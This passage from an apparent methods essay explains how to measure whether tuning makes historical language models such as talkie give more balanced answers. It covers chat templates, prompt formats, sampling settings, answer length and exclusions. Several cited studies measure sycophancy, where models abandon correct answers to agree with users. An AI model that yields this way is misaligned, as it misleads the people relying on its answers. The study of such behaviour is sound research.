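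The finished talkie-box shares its pretraining with the official tuned talkie, so if their rates differ under the same format and sampling, the tuning must be the cause. Talkie-box is not a clean control, however, because N8Programs later trained it on responses that Claude preferred and deliberately gave it slightly more modern views.

A series of checkpoints, one from each training stage, would show where the balance entered, but outsiders would have to repeat talkie's stages to get one. The size of each step would also depend on the steps before it. The invented judge that multiplied the odds of a balanced answer by 7.4 would add 45 percentage points to a model that started at 20 per cent, but only about 11 to one that started at 2 per cent. If period encyclopaedias had first moved the model from 2 to 20 per cent, part of the later rise would be due to them.

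Comparing the 1930 base model with its modern twin, which the talkie team trained on 260 billion tokens of web pages, gives only a rough idea of how much leaked modern text could matter. To use invented figures, if the twin were 30 points more balanced and 1 per cent of the 1930 corpus were modern, simple mixing would raise the 1930 model's rate of balanced framing by 0.3 points. The effect could be larger, because the model's answer to a prompt can draw heavily on a few rare documents. The talkie team also cautions that the two corpora differ in subject matter as well as date. Web pages may contain more product comparisons and fewer sermons, which could affect how balanced the models are regardless of how people argued in either period.

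### Comparing the change in two families

A difference in differences compares how much talkie changed in tuning with how much TypewriterLM changed under its stricter rules:

difference in differences = D(talkie) − D(TypewriterLM)

Each base model is the control for its own family, so any fixed difference between the families cancels out. If elicitation and the period register contributed equally to both families, the result would measure how much talkie's modern share exceeds TypewriterLM's. It would not measure talkie's whole modern share, because TypewriterLM's tuning also involved Claude Opus and an LLM judge.

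The contributions are unlikely to be equal. The lenient recall scores reported by Luo and colleagues show that tuning can affect the two families very differently, even on a measure that has little to do with modern attitudes. Tuning raised talkie's score by 44.5 points and that of TypewriterLM's larger-dataset version by 14.2, a difference in differences of about 30 points. Talkie has nearly twice as many parameters and almost five times as many tokens in its corpus, its cutoff is 17 years later, and its tuning was more extensive. The two models were also tested on different events because their cutoffs differ. A 30-point gap in balance could have the same causes, so it should not all be attributed to Claude.

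The result also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or in odds. With the invented judge above, a family starting at 20 per cent would gain 34 points more than one starting at 2 per cent, even though the judge treated both alike. Comparing changes in the odds would correctly show no difference. Since nobody knows beforehand which scale suits real tuning, researchers should calculate the result on both and be wary if the conclusions disagree.

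Yakura and colleagues met a similar obstacle when they compared talkie with GPT-5.5. Their requirements also cover what the comparison model holds constant, but they concede that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. They therefore attribute their result to the historical model as a whole, including its size and style. A base model and its tuned version are a much closer match, but tuning also changes several things at once, and modern influence is only one of them.

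Yakura and colleagues suggest the modern twin as a closer comparison for their own experiment. Using it to compare balance would require a tuned version. Jiminator has posted one, *talkie-web-13b-it-dpo (partial checkpoint)*, trained by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. It stops at step 1,500 of a planned 4,000 and does not include the final round of chats that the official talkie went through. A completed version with the official recipe would show whether the same tuning adds more balance to a historical model than to a web model. It would not isolate the modern share of that balance, because the same modern judge would have influenced both models.

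The five Ranke-4B models are the same size but have different cutoff dates. If their developers tuned every version in the same way and released the checkpoints, researchers could see whether D changes with the cutoff. They would still need a version tuned without modern help to find out how much of D came from that help.

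## How can the same question be put to a model that answers and a model that only continues text?

To calculate D, researchers have to give the base model and the tuned model the same prompt, but the prompts can differ even when the question is worded identically. When someone types "Should women have the vote?" into a chat window, the software adds special tokens that the tuned model has learned to treat as a cue to answer. A base model would receive only the question. If the tuned model then gives two sides more often, the cause could be the tuning or the extra tokens.

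### What reaches each model

A chat template is the fixed pattern of special tokens that marks the user's and the assistant's turns. Typically one token opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that this last token signals that a reply comes next. Because it came before every answer in the tuning data, it can lead the model to reproduce the length, tone and structure of those answers whatever the question is.

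The talkie base model apparently has no chat tokens. *talkie-1930-13b-base (vLLM-servable repackage)*, agaralon's adaptation of the checkpoint for common software, lists a vocabulary of 65,536 entries. The tuned model has 65,540, and the four extra entries are the chat tokens. Xiaoning Wang's port of the base model on Hugging Face also lists 65,540 for the base model, but much of its description comes from the tuned model's page, so the figure may too. Both ports state that the base model has no chat template.

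If someone sends the base model a prompt in the chat template, a one-sided or incoherent answer would reveal little about what the model learned from its corpus. With 65,536 entries, the program would either fail or break each chat marker into ordinary characters, giving the model a run of brackets and bars unlike anything in a book from 1930. If a port added the four missing entries, their values would be arbitrary, since pretraining never used them. The documentation for PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, describes a similar problem with Llama 3 Base, a modern model whose extra special tokens are untrained, and recommends a different prompt format.

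Researchers who reuse the example code for talkie could easily make an unfair comparison by accident, because the code prompts the two models differently. It gives the base model unfinished sentences, such as "If scientists discover life on other planets,", through generate(). It gives the tuned model questions through chat(), which takes messages labelled by role. The examples also use generate() to ask the tuned model for an essay, with no note on whether the function adds the chat template in that case. Researchers should print the exact tokens each model receives before collecting any answers.

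### How much a template can change an answer

In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured how often models give disclaimers such as "I'm just a language model". This is related to balanced framing, which none of the recent studies of chat templates measured. He put questions such as "What does it feel like to be you?" to eight pairs of modern base and tuned models and used a Claude model to check each answer for disclaimers. The base models, prompted in plain text, gave a disclaimer 12 per cent of the time. The tuned models did so 36 per cent of the time in plain text and 53 per cent with their chat templates.

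The base and tuned models differ by 24 points when both receive plain text, and by 41 points when the base models receive plain text and the tuned models receive their templates. Someone who made only the second comparison might attribute all 41 points to tuning, although 17 of them appear only when the templates are used.

A mismatched comparison can reverse a result. In the same study, Maczan counted answers that claimed feelings or experiences. These made up 5.5 per cent of answers from the base models, 15 per cent from the tuned models in plain text and 1 per cent from the tuned models with templates. Tuning therefore seems to make such claims more common if both models get plain text, but less common if only the tuned model gets a template.

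Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found much smaller effects. They tested whether models change a correct answer to agree with a user, and ran all 13 checkpoints, base and tuned, in both plain text and a chat template. The template neither created nor removed the behaviour, but it affected some details, such as how firmly two of the tuned models held their answers.

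The two studies measured different kinds of output, which may explain the disagreement. Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and measured the probability of each answer letter immediately after the word "Answer", so the template could do little to change how the model replied. Maczan scored free text of up to 500 tokens. Balanced framing is also a property of free text, so his result is probably the better guide to how a template could affect it.

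Templates also make a model's answers more alike. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) tested five tuned models on nine tasks, such as finishing a story or inventing a news item. In 41 of the 45 comparisons, answers varied more with a bare instruction than with the full chat template. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) reports a similar pattern when fourteen models wrote a metaphor about time. With templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver, while without them the models also compared it to mirrors, currencies and shadows.

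This variety across samples is different from balance within a single answer. A template that makes a model repeat one typical answer could push the share of balanced answers to a question towards 100 per cent if that answer gives both sides, or towards zero if it does not.

One response to these findings is to drop the template. *LLM DNA* (2025), which tries to work out which models are related from their answers, recommends this for comparisons that include base models. Removing the template from the tuned models improved its predictions by 1 to 3 per cent. But people normally use a tuned model with its template, and Yun and colleagues found that tuned models do worse on tasks that depend on following instructions when the format differs from the one used in tuning. Plain text is the fairer format for estimating the effect of tuning, but the results may not describe the answers that historians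 get from the chat version.

### One question in five formats

The table shows one question in five formats. The last format is a frame borrowed from period writing, given in three versions. All the wordings are invented, and the expected effects are predictions rather than measurements.

| Format | What the model receives | Likely effect on balance |
|---|---|---|
| Chat template | The question between the tokens for the user's turn, then the token that opens the assistant's turn | Raises it in the tuned model if the tuning favoured balance |
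| Role tags | The word "User" before the question and the word "Assistant" after it | Same direction in the tuned model, but weaker; uncertain in the base model |
| Plain question and answer | The heading "Question", the question, then the heading "Answer" | Lowers it in the base model |
| Unfinished sentence | "To give women the vote is" | Lowers it in both |
| Period frame: letter to an editor | "Sir, As to whether women should have the vote, I" | Lowers it in both |
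| Period frame: encyclopaedia entry | "WOMAN SUFFRAGE. On the question whether women should have the vote," | Raises it in both, or leads to neutral description |
| Period frame: debating society | "The Society met to debate the motion that women should have the vote." | Raises it strongly in both |

Role tags are turn labels in ordinary words, so a base model can read them, but they can affect tuned and base models differently. When Yun and colleagues replaced the special tokens with plain labels for the user and the assistant, the tuned models' answers were still less varied than with a bare instruction, apparently because the labels brought back some of the behaviour learned in tuning. A historical base model would not have this association. In text from before 1931, a label in front of a speech most often indicates a play, a trial or an interview, and "Assistant" might mean somebody who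 works in a shop.

A base model may also continue past its own turn and write the next speaker's lines. If that speaker disagrees, the output contains two sides, although neither speaker gave a balanced answer. Researchers should therefore cut both models' outputs at the next speaker label.

The dialogue can use speaker labels that suit the period, such as "HUMAN" and "TALKIE" in N8Programs's *talkie-box / tokenizer_config.json*. There, a preface introduces the second speaker as "a mechanical mind imbued with the knowledge of the world". A base model could continue this text as it would the opening of a printed dialogue. But the preface could add balance, because such a speaker may describe several views on a question where an ordinary person would take a side. A study that used the preface for one checkpoint would therefore have to use it for both.

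The plain question-and-answer format resembles catechisms, examination guides and newspaper columns that answered readers' questions. Most of these give a single authoritative answer to each question, often a short one. The base model's answers in this format may therefore be more one-sided than its corpus as a whole. The tuned model would probably be less affected, because it was tuned largely on questions and answers of a different kind.

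Period frames suit both checkpoints, which learned from such texts in pretraining. Researchers can also compare the answers with real examples of the genre, for instance by scoring a sample of actual letters to editors on the same questions. The disadvantage is that each genre's customs affect how balanced the answers are. Letters to newspapers usually support or attack something, whereas debate reports normally summarise the speeches on both sides. If a base model's answers were balanced in, say, 10 per cent of letters and 70 per cent of debate reports, neither rate would be its true level of balance.

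An encyclopaedia frame can produce dates, statutes and the names of societies instead of arguments, and these would count as neutral description. The frame is also closer to the tuning of the talkie model, whose developers turned reference entries into answers, so it may be unusually familiar to the tuned model.

### Sentences that ask for a verdict

Small changes at the end of a prompt can change what kind of answer follows. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gave 14 modern models, half base and half tuned, short descriptions of conduct to complete without a chat template. Some prompts ended in "is" and others in "is morally". Internal features that the paper had earlier found to distinguish moral from neutral prompts responded mostly to the word "morally" rather than to the conduct. When the prompt instead began with five example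 sentences and ended in "is a matter of", the models classified the conduct as a question of morals, manners, prudence, taste or evidence. Their first choice matched the human annotators' classification 81 to 92 per cent of the time.

A stem that ends in "is" therefore invites a judgement, and once the model has written "just" or "unwise", it has little room to present a second side. A stem such as "Whether women should have the vote is a question upon which" would have the opposite effect, because the most likely next words are that opinions differ. A prompt that refers to the opponents of women's suffrage may also produce their arguments more often, whatever the model learned about balance. Yao and colleagues found that mentioning one possible answer, without endorsing it, moved models towards it at least half as far as a professor's endorsement did.

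Yakura and colleagues, who compared talkie with GPT-5.5, used verdict stems. They started from survey questions, most of them from Gallup polls first run between 1936 and 1969, and rewrote each as a sentence with two gaps, "... is _, because _". A 1936 question about the birth control movement became "For married couples to use means to limit the number of their children is". They dropped the movement's name because a present-day participant might not recognise it, and kept moral words out of the stem so that any judgement would come from the model.

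They wrote between two and five stems for each question and tried them on the historical model. The wording often affected the completions for reasons unrelated to morals. The model completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy" as if it referred to childbirth until they added "deliberately". When stems about public relief began with the amount spent, the completions were about the size of the sum. One version of the question about married women's work produced a verb instead of a judgement under every prompt they tried. A scorer who saw only the outputs might have taken any of these as evidence that the model had no view.

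The model also tended to repeat its verdict as the reason when the prompt used the word "because". Telling it to avoid circular reasoning did not help, and words from the instruction turned up in its completions. Replacing "because" with a new sentence that began "The reason is that" solved the problem. In the final procedure, the model gave a one-word judgement, and a second prompt then asked it to complete the reason in at most twelve words.

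This procedure suited Yakura and colleagues' purpose of giving participants a clear position to guess, but it would measure balance poorly. A one-word judgement with one short reason can hardly present two sides, so B would be close to zero for both checkpoints. They also selected questions partly for whether the historical model gave a judgement rather than a description, which would exclude some of the subjects on which it was least inclined to take a side. GPT-5.5 often avoided a verdict, so they restricted its first answer to two possible values. In a study of balance, that restriction would remove the behaviour researchers wanted to count.

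The stems could still help to measure spread across samples. The team drew 25 completions for each question at the same settings and describes the results on euthanasia and the physical punishment of children as two-sided, meaning that different completions took different sides. If 13 approved and 12 disapproved, to use invented figures, the completions would be almost evenly divided, but no single completion would be balanced.

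### One phrase, two kinds of newspaper

Two base models can continue the same prompt in different genres. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained a series of Polish models on text published between 1800 and 1918. He gave two of them, with 107 million and 349 million parameters, the period phrase "Kwestya żydowska w Galicyi" ("The Jewish question in Galicia"), using the same sampling settings and random seed. Both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who encourages drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The larger one imitated a population study, with invented statistics that contradicted each other within a few lines.

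Kocur reports only one sample from each model for this phrase, which is too few to conclude that larger models are less prejudiced. Newspapers of the period printed both polemics and statistical surveys under such headings, so either model might have produced the other genre on a second attempt. Neither continuation was balanced, since the polemic gave one side and the survey made no argument. If a base model and its tuned version differed in this way, D could reflect the kind of article each wrote rather than how each handles a dispute. Scorers could check for this by recording the genre of every answer along with its balance.

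The phrase itself is part of the difficulty, because calling a group of people a "question" already treats them as a problem. Similarly, in English, campaigners used the slogan "Votes for women", while their opponents wrote of "female suffrage" in their 1889 appeal, and each phrase may lead a model towards the texts of the people who used it. Prompts that leave out the subject produce too few relevant answers. When Kocur gave the larger model 2,577 prompts that named no group, only about 12 per cent of the continuations mentioned any national, ethnic or religious group. Researchers should therefore name the subject, using several period names for it and giving the same ones to both checkpoints.

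### Example answers in the prompt

A base model can be prompted to answer a question by placing a few other questions and their answers before it. The most likely continuation is then another answer in the same form. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) made this method, which it calls URIAL, well known. It used one, three or eight examples, with the answers rewritten in a consistent style, and left the model's weights unchanged. With the modern base model Mistral-7B, the answers were rated 4.63 on average, compared with 4.44 for the developers' own tuned version.

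In a study of balance, giving the base model example passages is an attractive way to help it understand its task, but the examples can also strongly influence other features of its output. Kocur counted how often his Polish models used a spelling that later became standard instead of an older one. In its ordinary continuations, the larger model used the later spelling in 27 per cent of cases, close to the 33 per cent he found in held-out period text. After four example passages that used only the older spelling, the figure fell to 3 per cent.

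A base model shown four balanced answers may copy their balance, and four partisan answers could make it more partisan. Either way, B(base) would partly measure the researchers' choice of examples. Kocur also tried describing the style he wanted, using a heading that announced a newspaper extract from 1905 in the old spelling. In two modern Polish base models, the heading changed spelling by no more than one percentage point, while the example passages changed it a lot. Telling a base model to write impartially, or not to, would therefore probably have less effect than showing it examples.

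Another reason not to use examples written by a modern assistant is that they put modern text into the prompt of a model meant to represent 1913 or 1930. Question-and-answer books from the period are a safer source. The examples could also cover matters that nobody disputed, such as how to clean silver, so that they contain no arguments to copy. But an answer about silver still gives one correct method, and the model might likewise give only one view on women's suffrage.

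No set of examples is entirely neutral, so it is better to vary their balance deliberately. The prompt could have three versions, with four one-sided answers, four balanced answers, or two of each, all on subjects outside the test. If D stays about the same across the three versions, the examples are not responsible for it. If D is large with one-sided examples and disappears with balanced ones, the base model can give both sides when shown how, and much of the original difference probably came from how the answers were elicited.

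It would be prudent to use only three or four short examples, because the prompt and answer together may have to fit within 2,048 tokens. Wang's port gives talkie that limit, although agaralon gives 4,096, and eight URIAL examples alone took up 2,026 tokens.

### Crossing every format with every checkpoint

Researchers can separate the effect of tuning from the effect of format by running every checkpoint in every format, with the same questions and sampling settings. This is a crossed design. It gives a separate D for each format. The difference between two of these values is the interaction, which shows how far the apparent effect of tuning depends on the format:

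interaction = D(format 1) − D(format 2)

Maczan's study shows why every model has to be tested in both formats. He did not run the base models with a chat template, so the three rates he reports do not establish whether the effect of tuning depends on the format. If the base models had given disclaimers 12 per cent of the time with a template, as they did in plain text, the effect of tuning would be 24 percentage points in plain text and 41 in the template, an interaction of 17 points. If the template had raised their rate to 29 per cent, the effect would be 24 points in both formats, with no interaction.

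Even when the wording is the same, a difference in format can affect the comparison. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) uses the same phrasing for the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, but puts it in a chat template for the tuned model and in plain text for the base model. Some components that contribute to agreement with the user had more than twice the effect in the tuned version. The template could account for part of that difference.

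Talkie's base model can't be run in the chat template because it has no entries for the chat tokens. Researchers can still run the tuned model in its template and report the result, but they should not subtract any base rate from it. Role tags are the closest format that works with both checkpoints, so the difference between the tuned model's rates with role tags and with the template shows roughly how much the special tokens add.

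The following figures are invented, and give the percentage of balanced answers in each combination.

| Format | Base model | Tuned model | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template | Cannot be run | 52 | None |
| Role tags | 12 | 38 | 26 |
| Plain question and answer | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Unfinished sentence | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Letter to an editor | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| Encyclopaedia entry | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Debating society | 70 | 74 | 4 |

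Someone who followed talkie's example code would compare the tuned model in its template with the base model on unfinished sentences, and would find a difference of 50 points. In formats that both models can read, the difference is at most 26 points. The interaction between role tags and the letter frame is 22 points, which suggests that this imaginary model learned to give both sides in conversation but still writes letters much as it did before tuning. A historian would see a lot of added balance when chatting with it but very little when asking it to continue old letters. The average across the six shared formats, about 11 points, would not show this difference.

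The small differences at the extremes need more careful interpretation. Almost none of the outputs are balanced in the unfinished-sentence format, and most are in the debate-report format, so both leave little room for tuning to show an effect. The large differences in the conversational formats could also arise because the base model often fails to answer, so researchers should report both the answer rate a and the balance rate b for each combination.

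Even when researchers test every model in every format, some combinations can give unusable results. Yao and colleagues ran their base models in the chat templates of the tuned versions, but left OLMo-2 out of that part of the analysis because it stopped answering with a letter after the user's second message. They also made the two formats as similar as possible by ending both with the word "Answer", which in the chat version began the assistant's reply. This technique, called prefilling, would also let researchers start the tuned model's turn with an unfinished sentence. Both models would then continue from the same last words, which would make any remaining effect of the template easier to see.

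Each format also needs more than one wording. Otherwise, the effect of a single odd phrase, like the one talkie took to mean childbirth, could be mistaken for an effect of the format. Researchers should finalize the wordings before they see any scores and use the same ones for both checkpoints, so that they can't keep rewriting the base model's prompt until it gives the answers they expect.

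## How do sampling and answer length change the result?

The value of D for the same two checkpoints and prompts can differ between studies, because researchers choose how to sample words from the models' probabilities, how long answers can be, and which answers to discard.

### From probabilities to words

The simplest rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token, so it gives essentially the same answer every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, which researchers can adjust first. Temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one favours the likely tokens, and a higher one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. Top-p sampling selects tokens from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches p, and discards the rest.

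In this example, which uses invented figures, both models have just written a paragraph in favour of votes for women. "Moreover" would continue the case, "But" would begin the other side, and "CHAPTER" would start a new text. The base model gives these words probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 per cent, and the tuned model gives them 7, 92 and 1 per cent. The table shows the chance of "But" under each sampling rule.

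| Decoding rule | Base model (%) | Tuned model (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 35 | 92 | 57 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 25 | 99 | 74 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 37 | 81 | 44 |
| Top-p 0.9, temperature 1 | 37 | 100 | 63 |
| Greedy | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The measured difference between the same two models ranges from 44 to 100 points. Lowering the temperature makes each model choose its most likely word more often, which exaggerates the difference here because the two models have different most likely words. If "Moreover" were the most likely word in both models, greedy decoding would give zero for both and hide any difference.

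High temperatures make unwanted continuations more likely. At a temperature of 1.5, the base model's chance of starting a new chapter doubles from 5 to 10 per cent. The problem is worse with a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 modern models and found sensible continuations scattered among nonsensical ones far down the probability ranking. Raising the temperature moved much of the probability to the nonsensical words before it recovered the rarer sensible ones. A cut-off such as top-p doesn't solve this, because it either excludes some sensible words or admits some nonsensical ones.

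Tuned models are usually less sensitive to sampling settings. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) estimated the effective number of plausible next tokens as a model generates text. Tuning typically cut this number by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. On science and mathematics exam questions, the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-70B scored 78.0 and 78.5 per cent when both used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9. When both used a temperature of 1 with no cut-off, they scored 63.5 and 75.9 per cent, so the gap grew from 0.5 to 12.4 points.

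Sampling at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off is the natural main setting for measuring balance, because it draws from the distribution the model learned. But a historical base model may ramble a lot at that setting, so researchers should repeat the study with a less random setting and report D for both.

### Balance inside one answer and spread across answers

Tuning can increase the balance inside each answer while reducing the spread across samples. Suppose that each model answers "Should women have the vote?" 100 times, with these invented results:

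| | For | Against | Balanced | Mean stance | Balance rate | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0 | 10% | 41.5% |
| Tuned model | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 80% | 66% |

Tuning raised the balance rate by 70 points. The mean stance, which counts an answer in favour as +1, one against as −1 and a balanced one as 0, is zero for both models, so a researcher who reported only that average would miss the change.

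The answers also became less varied. The last column gives the chance that two answers drawn at random belong to the same category, which is the sum of the three squared shares. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call this kind of measure the collision probability. The base model gives varied, partisan answers, while the tuned model gives balanced answers that closely resemble one another. A historian might reasonably prefer the base model's answers as evidence of a divided public, even though hardly any of them is balanced.

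Each question needs several samples, because a single greedy answer would misreport both properties. The base model would probably give a one-sided answer and the tuned model a balanced one. If every question followed this pattern, the balance rates would be 0 and 100 per cent, and D would be 100 points instead of 70. The base model's answer would also suggest a firm position for or against women's suffrage, when the model is evenly divided. Even these results are not certain, because greedy decoding chooses word by word and may not produce an answer in the most common category.

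Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found the same pattern in a modern pair of models. They put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, drew five answers to each, and had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while most of the chat model's were labeled "both". The chat model's five answers to a question also agreed with one another more often than the base model's did. The paper's title refers to this shift from variety across answers (distributional pluralism) to variety within a single answer (Overton pluralism).

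This is good evidence that tuning can increase balance while reducing spread. The size of the change is less certain because the sampling temperature of 0.5 could have exaggerated it, as in the invented example, and because the chat model's answers were much longer.

### How much variety tuning removes

West and Potts (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid replies. The tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and the one from Llama's developers gave it most of the time. The base model's replies were much closer to evenly spread, although 7 was already the most common.

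Asking for ten random numbers in a single reply gave a different result. Truly random lists of ten most often contain three repeats, and so did the base model's lists, but the tuned models' lists most often contained none. Tuning made the models' choices vary more within a reply and less between replies, much as in the suffrage example.

Poems also vary less between replies after tuning. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the meaning of repeated poems differed, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. A 70-billion-parameter base model scored 45.4 per cent. Versions of that model scored 20.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 per cent after DPO.

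Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the loss to people's taste for familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct responses, human raters tended to find the response that a base model considered more probable more helpful. They show that an idealised form of preference training would turn this taste into a sharper distribution. Among answers of equal merit,

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, with γ greater than 1

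This has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. It makes common answers more common, so it would not explain an increase in balanced answers that were rare to begin with. If γ were 2 and each category in the suffrage example were a single answer, the base model's split of 45, 45 and 10 would become about 49, 49 and 2. Real categories contain many differently worded answers, so this is only a rough guide. But if a mostly partisan model becomes mostly balanced, the tuning must have favoured balance in some way other than by favouring familiar answers.

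Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks a model for several responses and a probability for each. After DPO, this method preserved about 67 per cent of the base model's variety in poems, compared with 24 per cent for an ordinary request. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that it works about as well as, or slightly worse than, simply asking for many answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 87 per cent with verbalized sampling and 93 per cent with the simpler request. Neither method suits a study of balance, because both put different opinions into one output, and that range of opinions would look like balance.

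*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of diversity through 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks. On prompts about contested values, the 16 answers amounted to 4.6 effectively different ones in the base model and 1.6 in the finished chat model.

How much variety each stage of tuning removed depended on the training data. In the chat line, supervised fine-tuning removed 38 per cent of the base model's variety in meaning, averaged over the tasks, and DPO removed another 23 per cent. In a line first tuned on reasoning written by just two other models, the losses were 62 and 4 per cent. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 throughout, although the base model's recommended temperature is 1. The lower temperature reduced the base model's variety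 by 11 per cent on average, too little to explain the losses from tuning.

Karouzos and colleagues caution that their scores don't show which perspectives disappear. A fall from 4.6 to 1.6 could mean that every answer now covers both sides, or that every answer now supports the same side. Researchers studying balance would have to label each answer's position to tell which had happened.

The loss of variety is avoidable, according to Skobelev and colleagues. They compared the social survey answers of four small instruction-tuned models with those of real respondents. In three of the models, two answers to the same question matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did (median for each model). After further fine-tuning on enough real responses, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models began with more variety than human programmers, and fine-tuning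 reduced it.

This suggests that supervised fine-tuning moves a historical model's spread towards the spread of the tuning responses, which may differ from that of the whole corpus. Tuning on etiquette manuals would probably narrow the spread, while tuning on passages by many authors might preserve it. Luo and colleagues tuned TypewriterLM lightly, so it may have lost less spread than talkie, but this is a prediction.

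### Longer answers have more chances to turn

Suppose that each paragraph of an answer has a 10 per cent chance of turning to the other side and giving a reason for it. The chance that an answer of n paragraphs does so at least once is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This comes to 19 per cent for two paragraphs and 47 per cent for six. If the base model usually writes two paragraphs and the tuned model usually writes six, D is 28 points, even though a paragraph is equally likely to turn in either model.

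The real difference in length can be larger. In the study by Lake and colleagues, the base model's answers to the controversial questions averaged 37 words, while the chat model's averaged 412. The base model's answers averaged 203 words when its prompt included example answers. Some of the shift towards "both" could therefore have come from length alone.

The chance that an answer will turn to the other side of the question probably varies from paragraph to paragraph. Yang and colleagues found that the number of plausible next tokens usually declines as a text continues, so a model may become less likely to turn to the other side as its answer gets longer. But essayists often save objections until they have made their main case. Researchers can measure this by recording where each answer first gives a reason for the other side.

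Karouzos and colleagues found that the average length of a task's answers did not predict how much those answers varied. Length may still matter here, because a longer answer to the same question may be more likely to contain both sides. Their study did not test this, since it compared different tasks and measured variation.

One way to control for length is to cut every answer off at the same number of tokens. This shortens long answers but can't lengthen short ones. Lake and colleagues used a cutoff of 768 tokens, which had no effect on a model that typically stopped after 37 words. A cutoff of 50 tokens would make the lengths similar, but might end the tuned model's answers before they reached the second side.

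Scoring only the first paragraph gives each model one chance to turn to the opposing case. In the invented example, both models would correctly score 10 per cent. But a tuned model that always put the case for a measure in its first paragraph and the case against in its second would score zero. Paragraphs also differ in length, and a Victorian reviewer's single paragraph might contain more argument than a modern list.

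Researchers can also treat length as a covariate by fitting a statistical model that estimates how the chance of balance depends on both the checkpoint and the number of words. This method uses every answer in full. But presenting a second side takes words, so length is partly a result of balance, and adjusting for it can remove some of the effect the study is meant to measure. If one model averages 37 words and the other 412, there may also be few answers of similar length to compare, and the estimate will then depend on assumptions about lengths that one model rarely produces.

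The most informative check is probably to count how many answers have given both sides within the first 50, 100, 200 and 400 tokens, keeping answers that have already ended in the count. If the tuned model is ahead from the beginning, length can't be the whole explanation. If the two models are even through the first 100 tokens and separate only after most of the base model's answers have ended, length probably explains much of D. The raw rate for complete answers still belongs in the results, because historians read complete answers.

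### Drifting answers and the effect of discarding them

A base model may keep writing after it has answered the question, for example by finishing a letter to an editor and starting another letter or an advertisement. If the second letter takes the opposing side, it creates the same false balance as a second speaker in a dialogue. Scorers should therefore cut each output at the first sign of a new document, such as a signature, headline or chapter number, and apply the same rule to the tuned model.

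Longer outputs are more likely to drift. If each token had a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a drift (an invented figure), about 5 per cent of outputs would drift within 50 tokens and 39 per cent within 500. Forcing the base model to continue until its output is as long as the tuned model's would therefore produce more unusable text.

Discarding such outputs could bias the result, because the discarded answers may differ from the rest in how balanced they are. West and Potts removed replies that broke the rules of their task and continued sampling until they had enough valid ones. This probably did little harm, because they discarded only a small fraction of any model's replies, but a historical base model asked for an opinion might lose a large fraction.

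Suppose 20 of a base model's 100 answers are balanced and 80 are one-sided. The balanced answers are longer, so half of them ramble, compared with only a tenth of the one-sided ones. Discarding every rambling answer removes 10 balanced and 8 one-sided answers. That leaves 10 balanced answers out of 82, so the base rate falls from 20 to 12 per cent. If the tuned model is balanced half the time and never rambles, the exclusions alone raise D from 30 to 38 points.

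Exclusions can also raise the base model's rate, so researchers can't assume that the bias runs in one direction. If they discard every output that fails to address the question, the measured rate becomes b, the balanced share of the relevant answers, instead of a × b. For the invented base model that addressed the question only 40 per cent of the time, the rate would rise from 10 to 25 per cent.

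Karouzos and colleagues show that the measured fall in variety can depend heavily on which answers count as usable. On one programming test, less than 10 per cent of the fall remained when they counted only correct programs, so most of the base model's extra variety was mistakes. On a test of following instructions, 83 per cent remained. Software could check the answers on both tests, but it can't do the same for an essay on women's suffrage, and a modern scorer might mistake unfamiliar Edwardian rhetoric for rambling.

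Researchers should write the exclusion rule before sampling any answers. They should then report each model's balance rate with and without exclusions, and how many answers they discarded for each reason. Lake and colleagues used a separate category, "other", for answers that were off topic or gave no reply, so both rates can be calculated.

If some discarded answers are too garbled to classify, researchers can calculate the base rate twice, counting all of them as balanced and then none. With the 18 rambling answers above, the base rate would lie between 10 and 28 per cent and D between 22 and 40 points, so tuning would still have increased balance however they were classified.

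## How can balance be scored fairly in both models?

B(base) and B(tuned) both depend on a person or program deciding which answers are balanced. If the scorer misses balance in the base model's rough period prose but catches it in the tuned model's tidier answers, D will be positive even if tuning added nothing. Errors that affect both models equally matter less, because they shrink D but can't create a difference where none exists.

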